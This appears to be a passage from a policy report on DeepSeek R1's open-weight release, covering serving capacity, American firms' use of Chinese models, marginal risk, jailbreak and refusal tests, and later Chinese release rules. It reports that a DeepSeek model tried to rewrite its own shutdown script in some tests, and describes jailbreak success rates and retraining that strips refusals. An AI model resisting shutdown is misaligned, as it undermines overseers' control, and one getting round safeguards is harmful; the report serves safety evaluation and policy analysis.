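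Other tests give broadly similar speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second from each server of eight H100s, or about 2,800 per chip. The developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, cite 2,200 tokens a second for each H200. NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* gives a maximum of more than 30,000 tokens a second for one server of eight newer, faster Blackwell chips, enough in theory for about 260,000 of the lighter users.

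Speed for each user makes a bigger difference than the choice of software. DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22 tokens a second, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). SemiAnalysis tested H200s at 50 tokens a second for each user, with inputs of 8,000 tokens and outputs of 1,000. Each chip handled 982 tokens a second, of which about 109 were output. At that rate, a billion light users would need roughly a million chips, without spare capacity for peak demand. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* shows a newer chip doing the same job about 1.8 times as fast.

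Chip limits barely matter for serving a million light users, because that takes only about 17 servers, which a university or medium-sized company can rent. DeepSeek's whole service in February 2025 ran on at most 2,224 chips, not many more than the 2,048 it had used to train V3.

Chip supply becomes a limit only at a much larger scale. If DeepSeek had the 50,000 chips that SemiAnalysis estimated, and all of them worked as well as H800s, it could serve about 380 million light users or 38 million heavy ones, with no chips left for research. China as a whole has far more. Heim estimates that the silicon TSMC made for Huawei through a proxy was equivalent to about a million H100s, which could serve several billion light users but fewer than a billion heavy ones. Bigger models reach the limit with fewer users. Kimi K3 has four times as many parameters as R1, so at one byte per parameter its weights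 alone would fill most of three H200 servers.

This applies to operators who cannot buy the chips they want. An American or European company can run R1 on as many chips as it can afford, without DeepSeek supplying any. A chip shortage therefore limits Chinese companies' own services much more than it limits the use of their models. When a developer gives its weights away, foreign companies provide the hardware it lacks, although they usually keep the revenue.

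### Chinese models inside American companies

By late 2026 this had happened on a large scale, mostly with newer models than R1. On 20 November two Republicans, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their committees had begun investigating in April and obtained documents and briefings from three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the companies' answers.

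Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer worked it out.

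Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Spending figures, like download counts, are therefore a poor measure of how much companies use these models. The committees accepted that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

The main attractions are price, the freedom to adapt the model, and quality. Bot Mutiny reports that in the latest ranking the committees looked at, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) from the House Select Committee on China says investigators considered whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive or closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

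The chairs warn that the United States could repeat its experience with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Small American phone networks bought their products because they were cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairs' warning that removing Chinese models would likewise take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

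The evidence from the three companies is less alarming. DoorDash told the committees that it could need up to six months to replace one model in a larger system, but that it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. In their foreword, on the House Homeland Security Committee website, the chairs describe replacing AI models as "months of work". A company has to choose another model, adapt it and test whether its product still works, but it doesn't have to send anyone out to replace physical equipment. The change is much easier if a good alternative exists.

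Finding the models could take longer than replacing them. A developer can download one, retrain it, rename it and sell it inside another product, and the next customer may not know where it came from. A reasonable guess is that tracing every derived model across the economy would take years, but the chairs do not give an estimate.

Chinese models have also spread to public bodies and other countries. Stanford HAI cites a count of at least 72 Chinese local government agencies that had adopted versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025. Huawei sells access to DeepSeek through its cloud service in parts of Africa, and Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen for its main language model. The House committees found a July 2026 tender for a Chinese military cyber training centre that required DeepSeek, and another military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network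 with no internet connection. Military use was one of the main concerns behind the original 2022 chip rule, but an isolated network like this needs only enough chips for its own users.

By 2026, Chinese models led worldwide usage rankings on Hugging Face and on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to a congressional advisory body cited in The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. That body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues in *Two Loops* that wide use in factories and logistics produces data that improves the models further. This may hold within China, where developers often work closely with their customers. It applies less to Airbnb, which runs its own copy and need not send anything back to the developer.

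The chairs made 12 recommendations, including a national effort to build American open-weight models. The recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They would also introduce an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Without one, an official enforcing the ban would have had no simple way to tell that Composer 2 was partly Chinese.

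## What the unrestricted copies added to risk

Nobody can recall the copies of R1, but this matters for safety only if people can use them to do serious harm that they could not already do with search engines, hosted models or earlier open weights. Researchers call this extra harm the marginal risk of a release. R1 refused dangerous requests less often than its main American rivals, but there is much less evidence that it increased anyone's ability to do harm.

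### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) set out a framework for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add, and applied it to misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It concluded that there was too little research to show how large that added risk was, and that earlier studies had often looked at different parts of the problem. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review supported by some 30 countries, described broad agreement that marginal risk was the right measure. A release can also reduce a risk, for instance by helping defenders.

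To illustrate the measure, suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 technical questions. Search engines and textbooks answer 70 of them, and existing models answer another 15. A new open model that answers 80 of those 85 adds almost nothing, even if it never refuses. A model that answers all 85 and five more adds those five. In practice, a model might also save time by gathering scattered facts into one plan. Attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill, which a model cannot supply.

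A model's marginal risk depends on whether it can answer harmful requests as well as whether it refuses them. Most of the 2025 safety tests of R1 measured only whether it refused.

### DeepSeek's own tests

DeepSeek published a safety assessment in the supplement to the revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1*. Its researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for 1,120 in all. A version of GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and in a sample its labels matched those of human judges more than 95% of the time. The researchers then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232.

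| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions (%) | Unsafe answers under jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's guardrails | 8.5 | 4.3 |

DeepSeek's description of R1's safety without guardrails as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's is fair for the direct questions and for a further test in 50 languages, where R1 scored 74.2% for safety and GPT-4o 75.2%. It is not true under jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often. Without guardrails, R1 also gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, the highest rate of the six models, although DeepSeek writes that it handles these questions exceptionally well.

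DeepSeek's guardrails use a filter to flag suspicious conversations, which V3 then reviews to decide whether to withdraw the answer. Under jailbreaks, the guardrails cut R1's rate of unsafe answers to a twentieth of the rate without them, mostly because the system refused 87.3% of the requests. People who downloaded R1 got it without these guardrails. DeepSeek recommends that developers who offer R1 to the public add a similar system, but the MIT License does not require it.

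DeepSeek also admits that further training could weaken the protections built into the model. This is a problem for open models in general. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, until it refused almost nothing, while largely preserving its abilities. They note that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many earlier open models. A refusal rate therefore helps predict how a model will respond to ordinary users, but it is little help in predicting what a determined expert could do with the weights.

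DeepSeek made at least some of its safety comparisons after releasing R1. In April 2025, it collected rivals' scores on public safety benchmarks, including those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that February. DeepSeek may have run other tests before it posted the weights, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Congress in September 2025 that DeepSeek had not disclosed what testing, if any, it did before release (Clark, *Questions for the Record*, 2025).

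### What outside testers found

Testers outside DeepSeek agreed that R1 was easier to misuse than leading American models, but their figures vary enormously.

Robust Intelligence, part of the American company Cisco, ran the best-known test with the University of Pennsylvania. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that the two groups tried 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and that R1 blocked none. Cisco also reported that GPT-4o had failed to block 86% of harmful prompts and that Llama 3.1, an open model from July 2024, had failed to block 96%. By this measure, R1 was only slightly more compliant than Llama 3.1, which anyone could already download.

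Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, tested the 70-billion-parameter distilled model with 1,260 unsafe prompts because the full R1 was too large for their equipment. They counted 151 unsafe answers from it and 15 from OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI's guardrails, which the researchers could not switch off, had stopped 565 of the prompts before o3-mini processed them. The counts are therefore a reasonable comparison of what a user could get from each model, though a poor one of the models themselves.

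*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) compared R1-0528, the May 2025 update, with OpenAI's o3 using 120 harmful prompts and 96 jailbreaks. Anthropic asked the same version 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, and Clark reported the results to Congress.

| Tester | Model | Prompts | Harmful or unrefused answers | Same measure for other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania | R1 | 50 | 100% | GPT-4o 86%, Llama 3.1 96% |
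| Arrieta and colleagues | Distilled Llama (70 billion) | 1,260 | 12.0% | o3-mini 1.2% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | R1-0528 | 120 direct | 30.0% | o3 5.8% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | R1-0528 | 96 jailbreaks | 39.6% | o3 0.0% |
| Anthropic | R1-0528 | 24 | 83% | Two Claude 4 models, 46% and 50% |

The rates vary because the testers used different versions of R1, different prompts and different definitions of a harmful answer. Even on the same benchmark, HarmBench, R1 got a safety score of 35% in DeepSeek's own test without guardrails and zero in Cisco's. DeepSeek attributes much of its low score to copyright, since R1 would write out song lyrics when asked. A single percentage that covers both song lyrics and weapons doesn't measure danger well.

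CAISI's later jailbreak test of R1-0528 had results consistent with the earlier ones. None of these tests measured whether the answers would have helped anyone more than a search engine would.

### The biological weapons claim

The most serious accusation came from Dario Amodei in Jordan Schneider's interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, published on 5 February 2025. Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that people cannot easily find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model had done "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever".

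In the ChinaTalk transcript, he did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic tested, how many questions it asked or how it graded the answers. He also said he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next. News reports gave the first half of his answer much more attention than the second.

In March, Anthropic (2025) told the White House science office that R1 had answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear, but said the model did not show direct capabilities relevant to national security. The only figures came in September, when Clark wrote that R1-0528 had refused four of 24 questions that experts had rated as concerning, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

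Those figures are for the May update, so they cannot confirm what Amodei said about a model tested before February. Anthropic has good reason not to publish the questions, but without them outsiders cannot check how dangerous the answers were or how much of the information was already public. The Claude models also refused only about half the questions, so Anthropic cannot have considered every answer a serious danger.

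Clark also told Congress that DeepSeek's R1 models lacked capabilities that would create materially new national security risks. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and was using the same tests to argue for tighter chip controls, so it had little reason to play down the danger. That makes his statement the most persuasive published evidence that R1's marginal risk was low. Clark still thought R1-0528 could give people with harmful plans help that a better-protected model would refuse.

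### When R1 became part of the baseline

OpenAI measured marginal risk more directly in August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-funded attacker might, and compared it with models already available. The open models in the comparison were R1-0528 (an updated version of R1), Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 model. Seven months after R1's release, its updated version was therefore part of the baseline a new model had to exceed to add risk.

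In biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing, and about the same as o3. OpenAI had judged that o3 did not reach its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them substantially.

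R1-0528's lower scores suggest that it did not reach the "High" level either. This is not certain, because OpenAI retrained its own model but not R1 or the other open models, and retraining might have raised their scores. OpenAI also had an interest in the result because it wanted to release gpt-oss, although it published enough detail about the comparison for others to judge it.

### Who can see misuse

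People could misuse DeepSeek's hosted app even if the company had never published the weights, but DeepSeek can detect and block that misuse. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies run privately, because it cannot see what people ask them.

Threat reports from AI companies therefore deal mainly with hosted models. In September 2026, the news site Common Dreams described an Anthropic report on the misuse of Claude. According to the report, governments including those of China, Iran and Mali had used Claude to gather information about journalists and dissidents, and others had used it for hacking, identity theft and writing malware. Anthropic wrote that in biology, skilled users disguise their purpose with questions that look harmless individually, and the warning signs appear only when someone examines the whole pattern.

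Nobody can review private copies of R1 in this way. A count of known misuse would make the models whose providers look hardest for it seem the most dangerous, and a low count for downloaded copies would not show that they were safe. Investigators have to rely on other evidence, such as seized computers, malware that contains a model, or purchasing records. The Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek is one such purchasing record, although that use broke no licence.

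Even a proven case of misuse would not establish how much risk the unrestricted copies added, because the culprit might have done the same with another model. In the Claude cases, people misused a hosted model despite its guardrails. With a private copy, there is also no provider to watch them or cut them off. This probably matters most for long projects, such as a hacking campaign, because a hosted provider would have time to notice a pattern.

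### What people gained from the copies

The benefits of a release, like its risks, are limited to what it adds to what people already had. Researchers and companies could already download Llama and Qwen. R1 added a near-frontier reasoning model whose chain of thought they could read in full, unlike o1's.

Safety researchers used this access almost immediately. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) studied R1's chains of reasoning and found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and DeepSeek's later figures are consistent with this. Both models share the same base, so the difference may mean that training a model to reason weakens its refusals, which would concern every developer of reasoning models. Arrieta and colleagues could run their DeepSeek model on their own server, but had to test o3-mini through OpenAI's filters.

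The *International AI Safety Report* points out that nobody can make sure every copy of an open model receives a safety update. Inspecting R1 could therefore help later models more than R1 itself, because copies of the January version that people had already downloaded still had its weaknesses.

Local copies also let organisations keep their data on their own servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips. Elsewhere, an organisation often has to choose between running a modest model itself and sending its data to a stronger one abroad. R1's smaller distilled models improved the local option, but they did not enable these countries to train a leading model themselves.

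Gomes adds that safety protections can also be removed from closed models, because some companies let customers retrain them and researchers have weakened protections that way. This is a good argument against treating every closed model as safe. But the provider of a closed model can examine the training material and withdraw the result, which nobody can do with a private copy. Gomes also warns that restrictions may drive people to unsupervised services. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Those were public hosted tools, so the survey shows that workplace bans are hard to enforce, but not that open weights make people safer.

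Releasing R1 openly brought gains in research and data control, and the best evidence on the model's dangerous abilities suggests that it added little risk. Publishing the weights was probably reasonable, although DeepSeek could have tested the model more openly beforehand.

### Why a stronger model may be different

Amodei was more concerned with how capable a model was than with whether it was open. He told ChinaTalk that he would not want China to get a very powerful model through theft or release, but that a model without much power was not a concern either way. In July 2026, he said he had "never advocated" a ban on open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By this reasoning, R1 could pose a small risk and a later, more powerful model could still pose a large one.

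Open models have become much more capable since R1, including at cyberattacks, as the government tests of Kimi K3 showed. Wallace and colleagues reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was already treating its hosted ChatGPT Agent as having reached the "High" level in biology. If open models followed at the usual lag of four to eight months, one of similar ability would have been public by spring 2026. But the lag varies by subject, so this is only a rough guess.

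An open model can add risk even if it is weaker than the best closed ones. If the best hosted model could help a novice make a biological weapon but its guardrails stopped nearly every attempt, the novice would be left with search engines and older open models. An unguarded model eight months behind the frontier might then offer the most help available. The better the guardrails on closed models, the more difference such a model would make. In the March 2025 submission that discussed R1, Anthropic reported "concerning improvements" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's capacity to support parts of biological weapons development. R1's abilities were less worrying than Claude's, but it was more likely to answer dangerous questions.

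Comparing each release only with existing models can also hide a gradual increase. If five open models in a row each score 4 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, each developer can correctly say that its model added little, even though together they added 20 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points above R1-0528, so a step of this size is realistic. Developers can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed level of danger, as OpenAI did with its "High" level.

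DeepSeek commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to assess the updated V4 Pro. The resulting report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), found that the model broke safety rules much more often without guardrails, though its dangerous capabilities remained below those of the leading open and closed models. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026 now requires a comparison with the strongest existing models and tests without guardrails.

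*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare a new model with what people can already use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it remains unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones. For most of the models that followed R1, the public therefore has much better evidence about how often they refuse than about how much more harm they make possible.

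## Who can stop weights from being published

An open model that might be too dangerous to release has to be stopped before its developer posts the weights. The developer can decide not to publish, and the government of the country where it works can forbid publication or require a licence. For R1, that meant DeepSeek and the Chinese state. In the last three months of 2026, both set out conditions for future releases. Chip suppliers can make a model harder to train, but they have no say over what the developer does with the finished files.

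Either of them can keep DeepSeek's weights private, but another company may publish a similar model. This makes it much harder to organise restraint in publishing models than in training them.

### Why one abstainer is enough

To limit training, governments need the cooperation of the companies that supply advanced chips, or of those who already hold many of them. Heim estimates that the United States has most of the world's computing capacity, so even an agreement that bound only the American share would cover most large training runs. A developer outside the agreement could train only as much as its own chips allowed.

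Limits on the spread of model weights face a participation problem because one published copy can supply everyone. They fail as soon as a single capable developer publishes, however many others hold back. Secret training runs are hard to detect, but a government can still stop one after finding it. Once weights are published, it is too late to stop the breach, even though everyone can see it.

A hypothetical example shows what restraint can achieve. Suppose five developers, A to E, will each build a model with the same dangerous ability. A finishes first and the others follow in order at two-month intervals, so E finishes eight months after A. Each publishes its weights immediately unless it has agreed not to.

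| Developers that hold back | First to publish | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | None |
| A | B | 2 months |
| A and B | C | 4 months |
| A, B, C and D | E | 8 months |
| A, C, D and E | B | 2 months |
| B, C, D and E | A | None |
| All five | Nobody yet | Until a sixth developer catches up or one of the five changes its mind |

Four developers hold back in three of these cases, yet the delay ranges from nothing to eight months. When B stays out, the restraint of C, D and E achieves nothing, because B publishes before any of them has a model to withhold. If *l*ᵢ is the number of months by which developer *i* trails the leader, then

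delay = the smallest *l*ᵢ among the developers outside the agreement

The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of how much time an agreement gains. The reward for staying out also grows as others join. If A, B, C and D withhold their weights, E will have the strongest downloadable model, even though it is the slowest of the five.

Chip controls can lengthen the delay without E's consent. If a chip shortage put E 16 months behind A, the other four would gain 16 months by holding back. Slowing only the leader does not lengthen the delay. Liu Xiaojie (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, writes that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. If A made the same two-month postponement in the example, E would still publish in month 8, and defenders would have two fewer months between first seeing the ability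 in A's model and facing it in E's.

The leading American companies already keep their best weights private, for both commercial and safety reasons. This is much of the reason open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months. If DeepSeek also kept its weights private, the extra delay would last only until the next developer published. Zhipu and Moonshot released the weights of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 about six weeks apart in the summer of 2026, so DeepSeek acting alone would probably delay open models by weeks or a few months.

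The Chinese government could do more to stop publication because it has authority over all three companies. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so if the government kept their next ones private, stronger open-weight models would be delayed until a developer elsewhere caught up.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 14 bans and 26 restrictions. Companies can still export a restricted technology if they follow the rules for it.

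Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, gave part of the official explanation. Stan (2026) summarises its post in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*. CCTV News (2026) published the commerce ministry's answers to reporters. The table combines Stan's summary and the ministry's answers with the ministries' announcement.

| Proposed treatment | What it would apply to |
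|---|---|
| Ban | Models trained on China's "core data"; agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work; AI that generates and mutates malicious code |
| Restriction | Models trained on "important data", whatever their size; agents above a set level of performance; AI-assisted searches for software flaws |
| Automatic licence | Open release of AI technology; computing centres that Chinese companies run abroad; joint research that uses foreign resources |
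| No control | Use of a model through an API, app or website; technology already public through open release or academic papers |

The draft also sets thresholds for large models. According to the CCTV-linked account, these are training compute above 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or ability among the top ten in the world. The United States had used the same compute threshold for closed weights in its AI Diffusion Framework. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. A model would no longer meet the ability threshold once ten better ones existed.

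The draft mainly distinguishes between using a model and receiving the technology behind it. A foreign customer who sends questions to a Chinese model online receives only answers, and the draft does not restrict this use even if the model itself is restricted. The customer receives the technology when a Chinese company transfers it, licenses it or installs it on servers abroad, and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) says this is the activity Beijing wants to oversee. The American directive of June 2026, by contrast, treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export.

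Restricting weights while allowing hosted access suits both safety and business, because the provider can watch for misuse and charge for every answer. But a customer abroad could still collect a restricted model's answers and use them for distillation. Published methods are more likely to be controlled than they were in 2025. Cailian Press (2026), a Chinese financial news service, lists training methods for large models among the technologies the draft covers.

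Open release counts as an export of technology, but the ministry proposes to license it automatically and expects such exports to go ahead almost as soon as companies report them, so the government would usually learn about a release without deciding whether to allow it. The draft also exempts technology already in the public domain, so it would not cover models such as R1.

### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

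The list was a proposal, and the ministries accepted comments on it until 15 November. But they required companies to register exports of the listed technologies from 16 October until the revised list takes effect. Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control. They must state the technology's recipient, destination country, intended use and expected value. These requirements fit a contract with a named buyer much better than an open release, which has no list of recipients.

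On 22 October, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". MiniMax confirmed its own registration in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day. Yicai (2026) reports that the registration covers the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models. The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker, since it comes from Yuyuan Tantian and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

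The announcement calls for facts about the export and does not mention testing the model, although Stan's headline makes the process sound like a safety review by describing the companies as "cleared". Neither company needed the registration to begin working abroad, because people outside China had long been using their models.

Registration might even help Chinese models spread. The founder of a Chinese start-up told Cailian Press that small companies used to have to work out for themselves what was allowed, which often made them cautious about foreign business. A securities analyst expected the new procedure to reassure foreign customers who had been waiting to see how the rules developed.

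Catherine Thorbecke is more wary in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), which argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can. This seems right, because once companies have to register or obtain a licence before each release, officials can start refusing some releases without building a new system. In January 2025 the United States chose to leave published weights outside its controls, whereas China's draft controls cover publication but allow most of it.

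### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek published its own conditions seven weeks after the draft, in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The company restated its commitment to open weights and said the policy was meant to manage the risks while keeping the benefits. It now approves each model separately for release as open weights and for use through its website and API. Approval for hosted access does not automatically allow publication, because the weights do not come with DeepSeek's guardrails.

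The policy covers four risk areas:

- **Cyberattacks**, especially on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, where a model might make it easier to design, obtain or use a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning persuasion or deception aimed at large numbers of people or at important decision-makers.
- **Loss of control**, where an AI system's goals diverge from what people intended and they can no longer direct it or shut it down.

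In each area, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in that channel reduce the risk enough. A model that can deceive people, for example, may rarely try to.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones, and gives it a level in each area. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company does not use an overall ranking. A model that trails the leaders on average might still be the most dangerous available in biology.

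| Level | How the model compares in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval from the ethics committee |
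| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Approval as for L2, and a red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek says a release must stay below. The company took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reports that there are five, each defined by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible.

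Every model DeepSeek wants to publish must also be tested without guardrails in all four areas. Tests with guardrails can understate the risk. In Concordia AI's November assessment, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with guardrails and 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers protections that still work after release, such as careful selection of training data. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company may pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to Ifeng Tech (2026).

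DeepSeek also plans to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and the model's marginal and cumulative contribution, according to the technology site Zhidx (2026). The cumulative figure is a sensible guard against a series of small increases, but DeepSeek has not published a numerical limit for it.

Zhidx reports that DeepSeek has promised its licences and terms of use will cover the harms in the four areas. This is hard to reconcile with the MIT License, which DeepSeek still uses for most of its weights and which does not restrict use. The company would need another licence or additional terms to forbid harmful uses of downloaded models, and even those would not physically prevent such uses.

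### Who approves a release

The new ethics committee must approve any L2 or L3 model before it is released as open weights. The committee also oversees the policy, reviews major changes to it and receives reports of serious incidents. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts when it thinks this is necessary.

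DeepSeek requires its safety testers to be independent of the teams that manage releases. This makes it harder for someone with a deadline to change a test result. But managers and product staff, who have reason to want the release, help decide what to do with the result, and no outsider is guaranteed a vote.

The model card that DeepSeek publishes with each model must confirm that the assessment took place, summarise the results and explain why the company went ahead. However, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 safety margin, so readers may learn that a margin exists without being able to check its size.

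Even the status of the policy is uncertain. Guancha reported on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, but gave no reason. It published screenshots of the company's transparency page from 3 and 4 December. TechNode and Yicai had described the policy as published in reports earlier on 4 December, which is consistent with a removal later that day. ChinaTechNews wrote about the policy on 5 December without mentioning a removal.

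The screenshots make the report credible, but they do not show whether DeepSeek abandoned the policy, was correcting the file or had posted it too early. The company could still be following the policy internally. Outsiders still have the text, but they would find it harder to hold DeepSeek to it now that the company no longer displays it. Guancha worked from copies that other people had saved, and people would similarly keep copies of a model if its developer regretted releasing it.

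### A threshold that rivals can raise

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other companies have released, so a model can move to a lower level without changing. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of cyberattack skills and the best closed one scores 80. DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 65, which puts it at L2. Before the committee decides, a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 70. DeepSeek's model now scores below the best open one, so it falls to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval in that area.

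This policy follows from the idea of marginal risk, but it also builds the participation problem into the company's own rules. Even if every developer adopted it, the least cautious one would raise the L1 ceiling for the others each time it published a stronger model. The American threshold for closed weights would have risen in much the same way.

The boundary of L3 also moves as closed models improve. A model that scores 80 is at L3 while the best closed model also scores 80, but not after a closed model reaches 90, although the first model is just as dangerous. The red lines are more stable because they describe harm rather than how a model compares with its rivals. But DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only at L2 and L3. If a rival had already published a model that crossed a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model could also cross it and still count as L1, so it would not need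 the analysis. The standard assessment might still detect the problem.

How much this matters depends on whether other developers exercise restraint. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also said they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to lower the risks of publishing the weights. This approach has an advantage over guardrails because any ability the developers remove is missing from every downloaded copy. But it also makes the models less useful to people who want to find and repair flaws in their own software, and someone with enough data and computing power might train the ability back in.

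These steps make it less likely that a rival will publish a highly capable hacking model next month. But three companies decided on them separately, and none of the decisions binds Moonshot or Zhipu, which released the strongest open models of summer 2026.

### Where R1 would have fallen

DeepSeek had no such levels in January 2025. Applying them to R1 means comparing it with o1, the leading closed reasoning model, and with open models such as V3 and Llama 3.1. The available tests do not match the four risk areas well, so the levels in the table are guesses.

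| Risk area | Evidence about R1 | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Nearly equal to o1 in programming contests, but solved only 16.7% of CAISI's later security challenges | L2, or L3 if testers relied on programming scores |
| Chemical and biological risks | 71.5% on graduate-level science, compared with 75.7% for o1 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | No suitable comparison with o1 | Unclear |
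| Loss of control | Could not use tools, which limits what a model can do by itself | L1 or L2 |

R1 was clearly stronger at reasoning than earlier open models, so it was probably above L1 in at least one area. L2 is the best overall guess. A strict assessor could have argued for L3 because R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming, but those are not risk areas in themselves.

At L2, DeepSeek would have had to test R1 without guardrails before publishing it. It would then have known how easily jailbreaks got past R1's refusals, and might have trained the model to refuse more reliably. The committee would probably still have approved the release, since the best evidence suggests that R1 added little risk. L2 would likely have delayed the release and improved its documentation without preventing it.

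China's draft rules would probably have delayed R1 even less. The model was well below the draft's thresholds for training compute and parameters, so only the top-ten test would have covered it. An open release would then have qualified for an automatic licence, unless officials had made an exception.

### Whether the limits would hold

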